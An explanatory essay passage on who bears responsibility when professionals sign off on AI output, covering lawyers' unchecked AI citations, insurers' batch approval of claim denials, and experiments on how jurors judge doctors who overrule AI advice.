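LoDuca acted like a teacher who clicks "approve" without reading the essay. He was hardly in a moral crumple zone, because he had plenty of control. A lawyer can look up a citation in minutes and get a clear answer, and the duty to check is older than AI. It is much harder to check whether an essay deserves 12 or 14, or whether a faint shadow is a tumour. Holding the signer responsible works well for errors that a signer can easily find, but it would be unfair for errors that most careful professionals would miss.

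The fine is also meant to make other lawyers check their citations. The growing number of cases suggests that the threat of a fine isn't enough by itself, but AI use has grown too, so the share of lawyers who fail to check may have fallen. A court or law firm could add software that looks up every citation before filing, which would catch the error even if the lawyer didn't check.

### Insurers' review queues

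A reviewer's signature means less when that person has to sign thousands of decisions. US health insurers process more than five billion claims a year, and Knight describes how a large insurer may handle the AI's recommendations. Each recommendation enters a queue with a confidence score and a suggested action. Reviewers concentrate on the most complex cases, skim the rest for anything odd and approve them as a batch. The system then records a reviewer's name and a time for every case.

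The batch may include claims that nobody considered individually. If so, the insurer is using the independent model regardless of what is in the log, just like a teacher who approves essays without reading them.

In 2023 ProPublica reported an extreme example from the insurer Cigna. Software picked out claims where the test or treatment didn't match an approved diagnosis, and company doctors signed the denials in batches. They denied more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna objected that the system used simple sorting, not AI, and that it sped up payment for routine procedures. But the review time matters more here than the kind of software, because no doctor can read a patient's file in 1.2 seconds.

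Knight adds that insurers often can't reconstruct a decision later. They can show that someone looked at the claim, but not the exact data, rules and recommendation that person saw. If a patient challenges a denial from March, the insurer may have only its current rules to explain it. CureIS, the company behind the article, has a commercial interest in better records, but the point also applies to marking. A school that changed the AI's instructions in May can't explain a mark from March unless it kept the old ones.

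An insurer could keep the evidence with each decision, record how long the reviewer had it open, and list batch approvals separately from individual ones. Honest labels would have a drawback for the insurer, because regulators would see how many denials no doctor had judged. An insurer that signed medical denials in batches would now be breaking the law in Arizona.

### How jurors judge a doctor who disagrees with AI

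If a patient sues over a doctor's decision, jurors may compare it with the AI's advice. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, asked 2,000 US adults to judge a doctor whose treatment had harmed a patient. In each version, the AI had recommended either standard or unusual care, and the doctor had either followed or rejected the advice. Participants judged the doctor more favourably for accepting advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. A doctor who rejected unusual advice and gave standard care got no similar protection.

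In a later experiment, reported in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues described a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or lung cancer, and they varied what the AI had found.

| Radiologist missed | Sided with the patient when the AI missed it too | Sided with the patient when the AI had flagged it |
|---|---|---|
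| Brain bleed | 50% | 73% |
| Lung cancer | 64% | 79% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version. Jurors can reasonably give the AI's warning some weight, because a doctor who has been told where to look has less excuse for missing something. But the warning seems to matter less if the AI often raises false alarms, and participants tended to blame the radiologist less when the researchers told them how often the AI was wrong.

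The participants read short summaries, without witnesses, cross-examination or jury deliberation, so the percentages don't predict verdicts. But the results give doctors a reason to worry about disagreeing with an AI in writing.

Suppose an AI flags 100 scans, of which five show cancer. A radiologist who trusts their own judgement rightly clears 90 of the healthy patients but wrongly clears one who has cancer. That one case could end in court, with the AI's ignored warning as evidence. A radiologist who accepts every flag avoids the lawsuit but sends those 90 healthy patients for tests they don't need. Few of them will sue, because they will be relieved when the results come back clear.

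Fear of blame discourages reviewers from overruling the AI when they know something it doesn't, which is the most useful thing they do. The co-pilot model has the same problem, because software can log every warning a professional dismisses. In Germany's breast-screening study, radiologists rejected more than half of the AI's safety-net alerts. Most of those rejections may well have been right, but each could look like negligence if the woman later turned out to have cancer.

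A hospital can make it safer for doctors to disagree honestly with the AI by having them write a short reason at the time, such as "old scar, unchanged since 2019". It can also keep figures on the AI's false alarms to show a court, and promise to defend and insure staff who overrule the AI for a recorded reason. Similarly, a teacher who raises a mark from 12 to 14 needs only to write "source read in class".
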